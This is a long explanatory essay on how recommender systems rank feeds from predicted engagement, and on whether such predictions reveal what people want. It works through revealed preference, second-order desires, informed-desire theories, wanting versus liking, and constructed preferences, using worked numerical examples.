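# Does a Model That Predicts What Audiences Want Know What People Want, and What Would Make That Knowledge Dangerous?

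## What does a model that predicts an audience learn, and from what?

A recommender system is software that chooses which few items from a large stock a person sees, and in what order. Recommender systems fill the feeds of Facebook, TikTok and X, the home pages of YouTube and Netflix, and many of the playlists on Spotify. Almost all of them use a statistical model to predict how a person will react to an item, such as whether she will click on it, watch it to the end, comment on it or share it. The predictions come from records of what she and millions of other people did before.

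Predicting what an audience will choose may not amount to knowing what people want, because people often act on desires they would rather be without. Philosophers and economists have long disagreed over which of a person's preferences count as what she wants. Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, say the dominant account is that recommender systems estimate users' preferences and use the estimates to recommend good items. They argue that such systems lack a coherent normative foundation. The simpler question of what the models learn comes first.

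### From millions of posts to one screen

Platforms keep the details of their recommender systems secret, but the outline is public. Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022) pieced it together in *How Platform Recommenders Work* from company blog posts, engineers' papers, journalism and leaked documents, and found much the same four stages across platforms.

First, automated moderation filters remove items that break the platform's rules, such as nudity or public-health misinformation, or flag them to be ranked lower later. Millions of items may remain, too many to examine closely while someone waits, so a fast, fairly crude process called candidate generation cuts them to about 500 plausible ones. On a service where people follow one another, these are mostly recent posts from the accounts a person follows. On Netflix, where users don't follow one another, a version of the main model that needs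 less computation chooses them.

In the ranking stage, a slower and more accurate model scores each candidate, and the system sorts the candidates from highest to lowest. The score is based mainly on predicted engagement. Engagement is recorded behaviour towards an item, such as clicks, watch time, likes, replies, shares and return visits.

Ranking scores each item on its own, so the top ten could easily be ten clips about the same scandal. Re-ranking then adjusts the order by considering all the items on the screen together. Instagram's Explore page, for instance, penalises successive posts from the same author, and YouTube has experimented with a cap on how many similar videos can appear close together.

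*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) describes a system that generates candidates and then ranks them. The documentation that X (2026) published with its code ten years later describes the same structure. One component collects recent posts from accounts the user follows, and another searches the rest of the network for posts that resemble what the user has engaged with. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind modern chatbots, then predicts the user's reactions to each post, and a further step lowers the scores of authors who appear repeatedly.

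### Scoring two posts

Engineers call the scoring formula a value model. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, a philosophical paper on authenticity and feeds, reproduces a simplified one from Thorburn and colleagues:

Value = 1 × Pr(like) + 3 × Pr(comment) + 10 × Pr(share) + 4 × (expected dwell time)
− 6 × Pr(fake account) − 7 × Pr(low-quality news) − 10 × Pr(clickbait)

Pr(like) is the estimated probability that this person will like this post if it appears on his screen, and dwell time is how long he will pause over it. The terms on the upper line are forecasts of what he will do, and those on the lower line are guesses about what kind of post it is, regardless of who sees it.

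Suppose a man opens his phone late at night and the model has two candidates left to show him, a clip of two strangers shouting at each other in a car park and a short lesson on sharpening kitchen knives. The estimates below are invented, and dwell time is in minutes.

| Term | Weight | Quarrel: estimate | Quarrel: points | Lesson: estimate | Lesson: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
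| Comment | 3 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Share | 10 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Dwell time | 4 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Fake account | −6 | 0.01 | −0.06 | 0.01 | −0.06 |
| Low-quality news | −7 | 0.05 | −0.35 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Clickbait | −10 | 0.05 | −0.50 | 0.01 | −0.10 |
| Total | | | 1.84 | | 1.12 |

The quarrel ranks first, although the man is more than twice as likely to like the lesson. He will probably spend fifteen more seconds on the quarrel, and without the points for those seconds it would rank below the lesson. The penalties matter too, since the quarrel would have scored 0.84 and lost if the estimate for clickbait had been 0.15.

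Much therefore depends on the weights, which people at the company usually choose. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, describes one such choice in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023). In 2018 Facebook adopted a formula that counted a reshare thirty times as heavily as a like. The company later found that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material, and in 2020 it cut the weight of a reshare to 1.5.

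Twitter, now X, published its own weights in 2023. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, reports that the weights, taken at face value, made a reply worth 27 retweets and a reply that the tweet's author answered worth 75. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, Narayanan was pleased that the formula appeared to leave out dwelling on a tweet, because rewarding pauses favours trashy material that people cannot help staring at. The fifteen reactions that X now predicts do include dwelling. They also include blocking, muting and reporting, which carry negative weights.

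Thorburn and colleagues write that "no real platform optimizes solely for engagement". Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, drew on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. They report that the core of a ranking formula is typically a weighted sum of engagement predictions, and that the full formula often has hundreds more terms. Platforms include some of these terms out of self-interest. When Facebook stopped using several quality terms to rank the feeds of a random group of users, those users were more active after a month, seeing about 0.4 percent more posts, but less active after two years.

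Cunningham and colleagues also separate several things people mean when they say a platform "maximises" something. A company may set a goal for daily users or revenue, judge a team by its effects over six to twelve months, and approve a new feature after a trial of a week or two. The formula that ranks posts in a feed is separate from all of these. Its terms have to be things a model can estimate for one person and one post, so it uses predicted clicks and likes even at a company whose real goal is revenue.

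### Where the probabilities come from

Collaborative filtering, the oldest method, still explains the idea best. It predicts one person's reaction to an item from the reactions of people with similar records, and nobody has to know why they reacted that way. Amazon's version in the late 1990s amounted to "customers who bought this also bought that". Narayanan reduces the modern versions to one question: how did users similar to this user engage with posts similar to this post? Users count as similar chiefly because they engaged with the same things, and posts partly because the same people engaged with them.

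A refinement came out of a competition that Netflix opened in 2006, when it released 100 million film ratings by half a million users and offered a million dollars for the best predictions. The ratings form a table with a row for each viewer, a column for each film, and blanks in most of the cells. In a simple version of the method, every film has some amount of two qualities, say funniness and informativeness, and every viewer cares about each quality to some degree. If a viewer's tastes for funniness and informativeness are 0.9 and 0.2, and a film has 0.8 and 0.1 of those qualities, the viewer's predicted reaction is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.74.

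Matrix factorisation runs this arithmetic backwards. The algorithm starts with only the filled cells and searches for lists of numbers, one per viewer and one per film, that come close to reproducing those cells. It then uses the lists to fill in the blanks. It can recover something very like a genre this way without any information about genres. The qualities it finds have no names, but it doesn't need names to predict ratings.

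Netflix had about 18,000 titles at the time, but the same computation would be impractical for billions of posts. Later versions of the method use neural networks to give each user and each post a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. X still finds unfamiliar posts for a user by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results.

Training works in roughly the same way whatever the method. Engineers supply logged cases, each of which might record a person, a post, the hour, and whether the person clicked "like". The model produces a probability for each case, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to bring its probabilities closer to what happened. The target is always a recorded act. The log doesn't record what people wanted, so training cannot check predictions against that.

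Companies knowingly chose to train on behaviour because they had far more data on it. In a 2016 passage that Narayanan quotes, YouTube researchers explained that they trained on completed views, although users could also press a thumbs-up button or answer surveys, because they had orders of magnitude more viewing records. By Narayanan's estimate, someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of reactions to more than half a million videos. But Brown points out that a person who stops for twelve seconds at a flashy video has arguably decided nothing, and may only have stopped scrolling because his spouse was talking to him. In *Behaviorism is Not Enough* (2016), Ekstrand and Willemsen called reliance on observed behaviour the dominant paradigm for building and evaluating recommenders, and urged the field to listen to what users say as well.

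Some platforms now ask viewers directly. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey shown to randomly chosen viewers between videos, which asks them to rate from 1 to 5 how well the last video matched their interests. Viewers confirmed 48.3 percent of the videos that the company's earlier rules of thumb had marked as matching. A small model trained on the answers raised the figure to 63.2 percent, and its predictions now move videos modestly up or down the ranking. These are Meta's figures for its own product. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe were already using surveys of this kind, though one of them reported a correlation of only about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers.

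A survey answer is probably better evidence of what someone wants than a pause in scrolling, but a model trained on survey answers still learns to predict which answer a person will tap in the middle of a session.

None of these models is especially good at predicting what one person will do next. According to Narayanan, users engage with under 1 percent of recommended posts on most platforms and a little over 5 percent on TikTok. An estimate of 1 percent is exactly right if one person in a hundred responds, so a low rate does not mean the forecast is bad. Narayanan thinks the algorithms are imprecise about individuals but accurate in the aggregate, and that their power lies in the aggregate.

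### Simulated audiences and chatbots

Two newer kinds of model also predict audiences. A language model is trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, and researchers have begun to use language models as stand-ins for the public. They describe a person (a retired nurse in Ohio, say), ask how she would answer a survey question or respond to an advertisement, and treat a few thousand such answers as a poll. The model has learned from what people have written, and comparing its answers with those of real people is one test of whether it knows anything about them. Chatbots learn from ratings. Developers show people two replies to the same request, record which they prefer, train a scoring model to predict the choice, and then adjust the chatbot so that its replies score highly. Unlike a feed, which can only pick from what already exists, a chatbot composes its reply for the person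 using it. It is again trained on something people did, in this case quick judgments they made about replies they had just read.

### The midnight viewer

Suppose the man with the car park quarrel watches such clips most nights from midnight until after one, and says each morning that he wishes he had slept. The platform's log has his starting times, the clips he finished and a few angry comments, but not what he says in the morning. A model trained on that log correctly predicts that he will watch again tomorrow. Narayanan describes the same pattern in a TikTok user who dwells on an angry video, enjoys it in the moment and regrets it later. He blames the reliance on signals that users produce without making a deliberate choice.

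The word "preference" covers at least three things in this man's case:

- A revealed preference is one that observers attribute to a person on the strength of what he chose or did. His is for quarrels over sleep.
- A stated preference is what a person says he wants when someone asks. His is for sleep.
- An endorsed preference is one that the person stands by on reflection. His is probably for sleep as well, though the morning remark is only evidence of it.

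What people do can differ from what they say, even in harmless cases. In *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, Stafford compares the music he claims to like with the record of what he listens to. It is harder to observe whether people endorse their own preferences. Ashton and Franklin (2022) give the example of someone who enjoys a film as a guilty pleasure, wishing that he did not. A complete record of his viewing would look the same without that wish. We can't simply take the midnight viewer at his word either. He may complain about lost sleep because tired people are expected to, and if pressed he might defend that hour as the only one in the day that belongs to him.

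Whether the feed knows what he wants depends on which of these preferences counts as his want, whether the log contains enough to identify it, and whether a run of correct predictions amounts to knowledge. Whether such knowledge is dangerous is a separate question, which depends on what the system does with its predictions and whose purposes they serve. A good librarian may know a reader's weaknesses thoroughly and do him no harm, while a feed could keep this man awake for years with only an accurate prediction that he will watch the next clip.

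## What can it mean to say that people want something?

People use the verb "to want" for very different states of mind. Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (reprinted in Watson's 1982 anthology *Free Will*) lists several. Someone may want to do a thing although he feels nothing at the prospect, doesn't know that he wants to, sincerely believes that he doesn't, or would rather die than do it. So it is true but not very informative to say that the man who watches car park quarrels until after one in the morning wants to watch them. He may also want to sleep. Economists, philosophers and neuroscientists have proposed ways of deciding what he really wants, and their answers differ.

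### Wanting as choosing

Economists once explained purchases by utility, a quantity of satisfaction in the buyer's mind. Nobody could measure it, and by the 1930s most theorists had replaced it with the more modest idea of a buyer's indifference between one combination of goods and another. Paul Samuelson, then a doctoral student at Harvard, thought this change did not go far enough. He wrote in 1938 that if introspection cannot tell economists how utility behaves, many will argue that it cannot tell them about indifference either, and he proposed to start from what people buy.

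The proposal had a fairly narrow purpose. According to Econlib's short biography, *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, Samuelson wanted to tell from a consumer's choices whether a price change had left her better off. Suppose a woman buys only bread and coffee. Last year a loaf cost £2 and a bag of coffee £4, and she spent £40 on ten loaves and five bags. This year a loaf costs £3 and a bag £2, and she spends £40 on six loaves and eleven bags. Last year's basket would also cost £40 at this year's prices (10 × £3 + 5 × £2). She could have bought it again and didn't, so she prefers the new basket, and the price change has left her better off.

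The inference relies on an assumption that economists now call the weak axiom of revealed preference. If she buys basket x when she could afford a different basket y, she never buys y when she could afford x. In symbols, where p·x is the cost of basket x at prices p:

if she buys x at prices p, and p·y ≤ p·x, then whenever she buys y at other prices p′, p′·x > p′·y.

She passes the test, because at last year's prices the new basket would have cost 6 × 2 + 11 × 4, or £56, which was more than she had.

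In the standard history, as Wade Hands summarises it, the revealed preference revolution helped drive psychology out of the theory of choice. Samuelson himself was less radical. Moscati's *Not a behaviorist* (2019) reviews Samuelson's early papers and finds that he advocated ordinal utility from about mid-1938. Ordinal utility keeps a person's ranking of the options but drops the idea of an amount of satisfaction.

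On this view the midnight viewer wants the clips, because he could go to bed and watches them instead. But suppose that on Sundays he leaves his phone in the kitchen and is asleep by eleven. He has then chosen sleep over the clips, even though he could have walked downstairs to watch them. Either he violates the axiom every week, or clips on a phone in his hand are a different good from clips on a phone in the kitchen. We can't tell from his choices which description to use.

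The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen made the best-known objection in papers of 1973 and 1977. He argued that a choice does not show the reason for choosing. In his 1977 paper, *Rational Fools*, two boys find a large apple and a small one. The first boy lets the second pick, and is annoyed when he takes the large one. The first boy says he would have taken the small one himself, and the second can't see why he is complaining, since he got the small one. The first boy would have chosen it out of politeness, but a record of who ate which apple would not show that. Brown's example is a smoker lighting up, who may be enjoying a well-earned reward or feeling ashamed of having bought another pack. Sen concluded that observers need other information, "including introspection and discussion". Computer scientists have since proved versions of his point.

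Choices also depend on what is on offer. Stafford retells two examples from a book by Tom Slee. In one, a man falls down a well, and his friend offers to throw him a rope for a million dollars. He pays, but this shows little about his preferences beyond the fact that he would rather be ruined than die. In the other, a woman would pay $14,000 for a reliable used car and $10,000 for one with hidden faults, but can't tell them apart. She could offer $12,000, but no owner of a reliable car will sell for less than $14,000, so only faulty cars remain for sale. She buys a car she doesn't want, and the sales figures make it look as if demand for faulty cars is healthy. A person choosing between two thumbnails similarly can't inspect the videos before he clicks. On a feed, the same company also selects the options and runs the system that interprets his choices.

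Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) that revealed preferences mix a person's values with impulse, addiction, fashion and social pressure. Someone who puts career before relationships makes the same choices whether she is ambitious or giving in to other people's expectations.

### Wanting to want

If we can't tell the willing smoker from the ashamed one by their choices, the difference may lie in what each thinks of the desire to smoke. A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires, such as wanting not to want a cigarette. Frankfurt thought that only humans can have such desires.

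Frankfurt's main example is a pair of drug addicts who both give in to every craving. One hates his addiction and fights it. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to be the one that moves him. Frankfurt calls this last desire a second-order volition. The other addict never considers which of his desires he wants to move him. Frankfurt calls him a wanton, a term that also covers very young children and, in his view, all nonhuman animals. A wanton addict may reason cleverly about how to get the drug, but he doesn't care which desire moves him. The unwilling addict does care, and he can sensibly say that he takes the drug against his will.

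Not every second-order desire has this importance. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and would like to feel their craving so that he can understand them, but who does not want the craving to lead him to take the drug.

The midnight viewer is like the unwilling addict if he wants his desire for sleep to win. He is a wanton, at least about this, if he complains the next morning but has never asked himself which desire he would rather act on. He might also have thought about it and decided that the extra hour of viewing is worth being tired.

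*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) puts the possible combinations in a two-by-two table. The labels below are from the paper, but most of the examples are adapted to the midnight viewer.

| | He likes it | He dislikes it |
|---|---|---|
| He approves of that | Righteous pleasure: he enjoys the lesson on sharpening knives and is glad to | Righteous hatred: celebrity gossip bores him, and he is glad it does |
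| He wishes it were otherwise | Guilty pleasure: he enjoys the quarrels and wishes he didn't | Guilty hatred: he dislikes exercise and dislikes that about himself |

A log of what he watches can help to separate the columns of the table but not the rows. Ashton and Franklin write that one of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them. A recipe recommender that learned only the dislike would keep him from ever acquiring the taste. They think preferences about preferences are the more stable kind. A nearby burger restaurant can change what a woman wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy, though a chronic illness might change that wish too. They add that a person with a guilty pleasure doesn't necessarily want to lose it, so identifying the right cell of the table would not settle whether a model should stop showing him the quarrels.

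Frankfurt has to explain why second-order desires should have any authority. Watson (1975) objects in *Free Agency* that they are simply more desires, and that adding them to a conflict is "just to increase the number of contenders". The viewer might want the clips, want not to want them, and find his own disapproval priggish. A third-order desire would then have to settle the matter, and nothing would make the third order final either. Frankfurt anticipated this regress and answered that a person can end it by identifying decisively with one desire, a commitment that "resounds" through all the higher orders. Watson calls this arbitrary if it only means refusing to form desires of a still higher order. If the commitment is what counts, then the order of the desire doesn't matter, and people can commit themselves directly to a course of action.

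Watson's own account, which goes back to Plato, is that judging something good is one source of motivation, and that appetite and emotion are others, which operate whether or not the person sees any good in their objects. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet while seeing no good at all in doing so. More often, people see some value in a thing but want it far more than that value warrants. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends that the person would say, when calm and not deceiving themselves, make up a good and defensible life.

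This seems closer to the midnight viewer's situation than a hierarchy of desires. He probably sees some value in the hour, but at midnight he wants it more than he values it. Watson also notes that a strong desire can colour a person's judgment while it lasts, so the viewer may sincerely think at half past twelve that one more clip is worth it, and think so at no other time. That is a reason to give more weight to what he thinks in the morning than to what he thinks at night. But Watson also describes interference from upbringing. A man may feel that divorce is wicked long after he has stopped seeing any justification for staying married, and his guilt, like hunger, is then not a judgment of value. Regret about screens could have the same origin. It is also not obvious that the viewer judges calmly at seven in the morning, after five hours' sleep.

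Watson concedes that his distinction is hard to draw in terms of behaviour, since valuing a thing partly consists in being disposed to pursue it. But if a person were never inclined to act on a value he claims to hold, that would disconfirm the claim. A viewer who has never put the phone in another room gives some reason to doubt that he values sleep as much as he says.

Another problem is important for systems that influence people as well as observe them. In his introduction to the 1982 anthology, Watson asks whether the citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, whose rulers condition them from birth, might have second-order volitions that govern their conduct perfectly. They would then want what they want to want, but something would still have gone wrong. He admits in a footnote that the objection applies equally to his own account. T. M. Scanlon suggests that desires can also belong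 to us through their role in our lives and their relation to our other desires, whether or not we adopted them freely. By that standard, the viewer's desire for the midnight hour might be very much his own if the rest of his day depends on it.

### What a better-informed self would want

People often want things only because they are mistaken about them, so some philosophers have suggested that what a person really wants is what he would want if he knew better. Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), counted a desire as rational if it would survive what he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which the person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind. Peter Railton offered a more careful version in 1986. He imagined a traveller, Lonnie, who feels ill and longs for a glass of milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A fully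 informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids, and so, for Railton, clear fluids are what is good for Lonnie.

The midnight viewer might also learn that the quarrel was staged, or how a year of short nights has affected his memory and temper. If his desire for the clips faded once he had taken this in, it would resemble Lonnie's desire for milk.

Full information, however, covers much more than the facts about sleep. To compare the lives open to him, a fully informed viewer would have to know what each is like from the inside, including a monk's and a gambler's. Connie Rosati and other philosophers argued in the 1990s that someone who had absorbed all that might no longer share the character or concerns of the person he was meant to advise. He might find the clips tedious, but also the viewer's friends and favourite songs. Railton's version reduces the problem, because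 the informed self says what he would want his uninformed self to want, and needn't recommend his own refined tastes. It is still unclear why the viewer should defer to an informed self he doesn't recognise as himself.

Edelman and colleagues raise a more practical objection. Economists have tried to clean up revealed preferences by correcting for biases, or by leaving out choices made under special conditions such as addiction. But someone has to decide what counts as full information and which conditions are special. Preferences alone don't settle either question, so the decision rests on a view of how people ought to live. A company that set out to serve its users' informed preferences would have to make the same judgments about them. Edelman and colleagues advocate a rival approach, which would represent values together with the reasons for them. They admit that it is still mostly theoretical,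 but their criticism does not depend on its success.

### Wanting without liking

So far "wanting" has meant something a person could in principle report. The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, at the University of Michigan, use the word, in quotation marks, for something more basic, the pull that a reward or a cue for it exerts on attention and effort. They use "liking" for the pleasure of the reward itself. The two usually rise and fall together, but Berridge and Robinson found ways to separate them.

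The researchers needed a measure of pleasure that did not depend on how hard an animal would work. Rats, like human babies, respond to a sweet taste with rhythmic tongue movements and to a bitter one by gaping, so the researchers could put a solution into a rat's mouth and score its facial reactions. At the time, many scientists believed that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced pleasure. In the 1980s, Berridge, Robinson and a colleague destroyed almost all the dopamine in the relevant brain pathways of a group of rats. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without tube feeding. They would not move to get sugar, but they still liked it, and their faces showed the normal signs of enjoyment when sugar water reached their tongues.

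Later experiments tested the effects of extra dopamine. In 2003, Susana Peciña, Berridge and colleagues reported that mutant mice with unusually high dopamine levels ran more eagerly towards a sweet reward but showed no more pleasure on tasting it. An experiment by Cindy Wyvell and Berridge in 2000 comes closest to what happens on a screen. Rats learned to press a lever for sugar, and learned separately that a certain signal meant sugar was coming. The researchers then injected amphetamine, which releases dopamine, into a small region of the rats' brains and tested them with no sugar available. The drug made the rats press much more, but the increase depended on the signal. Their facial reactions to sugar didn't change, so they had not come to enjoy it more.

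Robinson and Berridge had already proposed in 1993 that addiction works this way in people. In their account, repeated use sensitises the wanting system, so the addict craves the drug more and more but enjoys it the same amount or less.

These findings plausibly apply to engagement. A thumbnail or a notification is a cue. A click comes after the cue but before the experience, so it can reflect wanting but not whether the person enjoyed what followed. If someone often clicks on a certain kind of content, a model trained on clicks will show him more of it even if he seldom enjoys it. Watch time mixes wanting and enjoyment, since a viewer may stay because he is enjoying a clip or because he is waiting for what the first two seconds led him to expect. Likes and survey answers come after the experience, so they can at least reflect whether he enjoyed it.

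The evidence for that last step is indirect. The cleanest experiments altered rodents' brains with lesions, mutations or drugs and judged liking from facial reactions to sugar, which are very different from a person's opinion of a video. There is some evidence from humans, since drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors lead a minority of patients with Parkinson's disease to gamble compulsively. The experiments show that the midnight viewer's nightly return is weaker evidence of enjoyment than it looks, but they don't show that he doesn't enjoy his quarrels. People can also like something without endorsing it, as the guilty pleasures in Ashton and Franklin's table show.

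### The case for trusting behaviour

Defenders of revealed preference have good reasons to be suspicious of these alternatives, which all appeal to something other than what people do. Stafford describes people who say they would pay more for healthy food but order the cheap burger at every meal, and people who say they want a town centre with independent bookshops but buy their books online until the bookshops close. People give up money to buy a burger and time to watch a video, but they give up nothing by answering a question. They also like to think well of themselves and want others to think well of them, so someone who tells a researcher that he would rather watch documentaries may be describing how he wants to be seen.

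The defence is also a moral one, because inferring what a man wants from his choices at least treats him as the judge of how to spend his evenings. If his choices don't show what he wants, someone else will have to say which of his desires are the real ones, and that person will tend to be educated and to look down on an interest in car park quarrels.

A careful defender of this view can also account for the viewer's regret. If the viewer buys an alarm clock so that he can leave his phone downstairs, or pays for an app that locks him out at midnight, those purchases are choices too. The problem would then be that the log omits them, and the remedy would be to observe more behaviour.

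I think a fair reader would call that the best reply available, and it works against a critic who merely quotes what people tell pollsters. But a person's choices can conflict. At ten in the evening the man sets the lock, and at midnight he looks up how to disable it. To say which choice shows what he wants, the defender needs something besides choice, which was Sen's point. The argument from cost is also weaker on a feed than in a shop. A shopper who does nothing keeps her money, but on a feed that plays the next clip by itself, a viewer who does nothing goes on watching and has to make an effort to stop. And the principle becomes absurd when applied without regard to circumstances. Stafford tells of an economist whose friend sees a sports car in a showroom and says he would like one. "No you wouldn't," says the economist, because otherwise he would have bought it.

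### Preferences made on the spot

Both sides of that dispute assume that the man already has a preference, which his deeds or his words reveal more or less accurately. The psychologist Paul Slovic challenged this assumption. *The Construction of Preference* (1995) reviews evidence that people often form a preference when asked for it, and that the result depends on how they are asked.

The central finding came from experiments with bets that he and Sarah Lichtenstein began around 1970 and later repeated with gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. One pair of bets was as follows:

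- Bet A: an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips, and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24.
- Bet B: a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips, and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5.

Each bet pays 9 chips on average. When people chose between such bets, many took the safer one. When asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, most of those same people priced the risky one higher. Their preference reversed when the question changed. A likely explanation is that naming a price in chips draws attention to the number of chips to be won, while choosing draws attention to the odds. Economists who suspected a flaw in the method ran their own versions and found the same reversal.

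If preferences can reverse in this way, it is not obvious which procedure shows the true preference. Clicking, pressing a thumbs-up button and answering a survey are also different procedures, and they may produce different preferences in the same person without any of them being a misreport. Brown describes an unhappy lawyer who starts wanting to be a painter only after a colleague asks whether she had always seen herself in the law. She formed this wish by thinking about the question rather than uncovering one she already had, but it may be no less her own.

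In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden make a related argument against behavioural economics. Behavioural economists document people's mistakes and then often try to work out what people would choose without them. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden say this treats a person as a rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell, and that nobody has shown there is such an agent. They discuss a cafeteria where customers tend to take whichever of cake or fruit comes first on the counter. A customer with perfect information, attention and self-control may still feel more like cake when the cake is in front of her. She has made no error of reasoning, so correcting her errors would not reveal a true preference that is independent of the food's position.

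The midnight viewer could be like her. He wants clips when the phone is in his hand and sleep when the alarm goes off, and there may be no further fact about which he prefers. But the argument doesn't establish this for every case. People have firm preferences about things they know well, and Slovic's evidence is strongest for unfamiliar choices and for options that are hard to compare. A viewer who has said for years, to different people and at different hours, that he would rather sleep, and who keeps buying alarm clocks, has a stable want in the ordinary sense, even if there is no rational agent inside him.

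### What there is for a model to know

If wanting something means choosing it, then a good enough model of a person's choices contains all the information there is about what that person wants, as long as it also predicts what they would choose from other options and at other prices. Even by this definition, a model that only predicts the next click on the current feed would be incomplete.

On Frankfurt's view, we also need to know which desire the man wants to win, and most of the evidence for that lies outside the app, in his struggles and his remarks. Watson's account requires evidence of what he would defend when calm and whether he ever acts on it, which would probably take months of observation and some conversation to gather. A platform could collect some of this evidence, and a chatbot that people confide in may collect a great deal. Idealised desire is harder to learn about because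 it belongs to an idealised version of the man, who doesn't exist, so no log could contain his choices. A model could at most simulate him, after its designers had decided what he should know.

The separation of wanting from liking leaves two things to learn, and a system that records only clicks has data on one of them.

If preferences are constructed, a model can learn how a person's answers vary with the question, the time of day and the order of the options, and for some of his wants there is no further fact to get right or wrong. But then whoever asks the question also helps shape the answer. A feed that starts another clip every thirty seconds helps form the midnight viewer's preference, so a prediction that he will keep watching is partly a prediction of the feed's effect on him.

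## Can wants be worked out from behaviour alone?

A man scrolls past one video and stops for twelve seconds at the next. Brown lists six things this could mean:

- He enjoys videos like the one he stopped at and would like more of them.
- It caught his eye, but he would be just as content with videos like the one he skipped.
- It caught his eye, but he thinks such videos a waste of time and would prefer the kind he skipped.
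- It caught his eye, but he thinks both kinds a waste of time and would prefer something else.
- He wasn't watching, because his spouse was talking to him.
- He watched it because he hated it, and he wants no more like it.

The log entry is the same in all six cases. A longer record would average out the effect of the talkative spouse, who interrupts good and bad videos alike, but it would not resolve the other cases. If angry videos always hold his attention and he always wishes they didn't, recording thousands more pauses would not make the log any less misleading.

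*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2023) makes the same point with an imaginary "smart" pantry, which tracks what its owner eats and reorders it. It always reorders the milk on time, and it finds him new foods that he likes. But he can't stop eating Doritos once they are in front of him, so he used to buy only a few small bags. The pantry gradually replaces these with large bags, and then orders more of them. The manufacturer has no incentive to overfeed him, since it does well only if he likes the pantry enough to buy another. The pantry was supposed to learn his preferences, but it has learned what he will eat instead.

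Such algorithms, the four write, "predict one thing while hoping for another". They call this an inversion problem because the goal depends on a mental state that the data don't record, so someone has to infer the state from the behaviour. Similarly, a submarine commander using sonar has only the times that sounds take to return, and to turn them into distances he needs to know how temperature, pressure and salinity affect the speed of sound in water. In their view, more data on clicks can't make up for not knowing how mental states produce behaviour, just as more echoes wouldn't make up for not knowing the physics.

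The problem also arises without temptation. A program trained on radiologists' reports learns to predict what a radiologist will write, but the hospital wants her considered judgment. Radiologists may make up to 25 percent more errors at the end of a shift than at the start, and as far as the four know, the developers of such programs don't record how long a radiologist had been working when she wrote each report.

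### An impulsive self and a reflective one

A company can go badly wrong by treating engagement as preference, as an invented example shows. Suppose that in the time a man spends on each item in a feed, he could get a value of 1 elsewhere. On feed A, he views 3 items worth 2 each to him, so he gains 3 × (2 − 1), or 3. On feed B, he views 12 items worth 0.5 each, so his net gain is 12 × (0.5 − 1), or −6. A company that goes by engagement ranks B first because he views four times as many items there.

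In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) explain why someone might stay for twelve items of feed B, using a model in which two systems share control of one user. The impulsive system reacts to the item he has just seen. If the item appeals to it, he takes the next one without considering whether to leave. If not, the reflective system decides whether he goes on. The reflective system also looks ahead and decides whether he opens the app at all. In the model, the reflective system's preferences count as the person's real ones. That is a philosophical assumption of the kind Frankfurt and Watson argued over, and nothing in the mathematics supports it.

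Four quantities describe a feed and its user:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective system while it is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else he could do in the time one item takes.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective system still wants more. The paper calls this the content's span.
- p is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive system, so that he takes another regardless. The paper calls this moreishness, as with crisps.

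The reflective system's interest lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each of them leaves him better off by v − W. After that he gets nothing more from the feed, but he can't leave until an item fails to appeal to the impulsive system. This adds p/(1 − p) unwanted items on average, and each costs him W. So, on average:

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

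If the net value would be negative, the user foresees this through his reflective system and stays away, so both quantities are zero. Feed B is therefore possible only if the user misjudges it or arrives without deciding to, for example through a video that a friend has embedded in a message.

The company's log contains session lengths but not net values. If nothing is moreish (p = 0) and items are equally valuable, a longer session means a happier user, so engagement is a sensible guide. The table shows what happens otherwise, using illustrative numbers with v = 3 and W = 1 throughout.

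| Feed | q | p | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cookery | 0.50 + 0.25 | 0.50 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Quarrels | 0.50 | 0.75 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Quarrels, more moreish | 0.50 | 0.80 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Quarrels, more moreish still | 0.50 | 0.85 | none | none | 0 (he stays away) | 0 |

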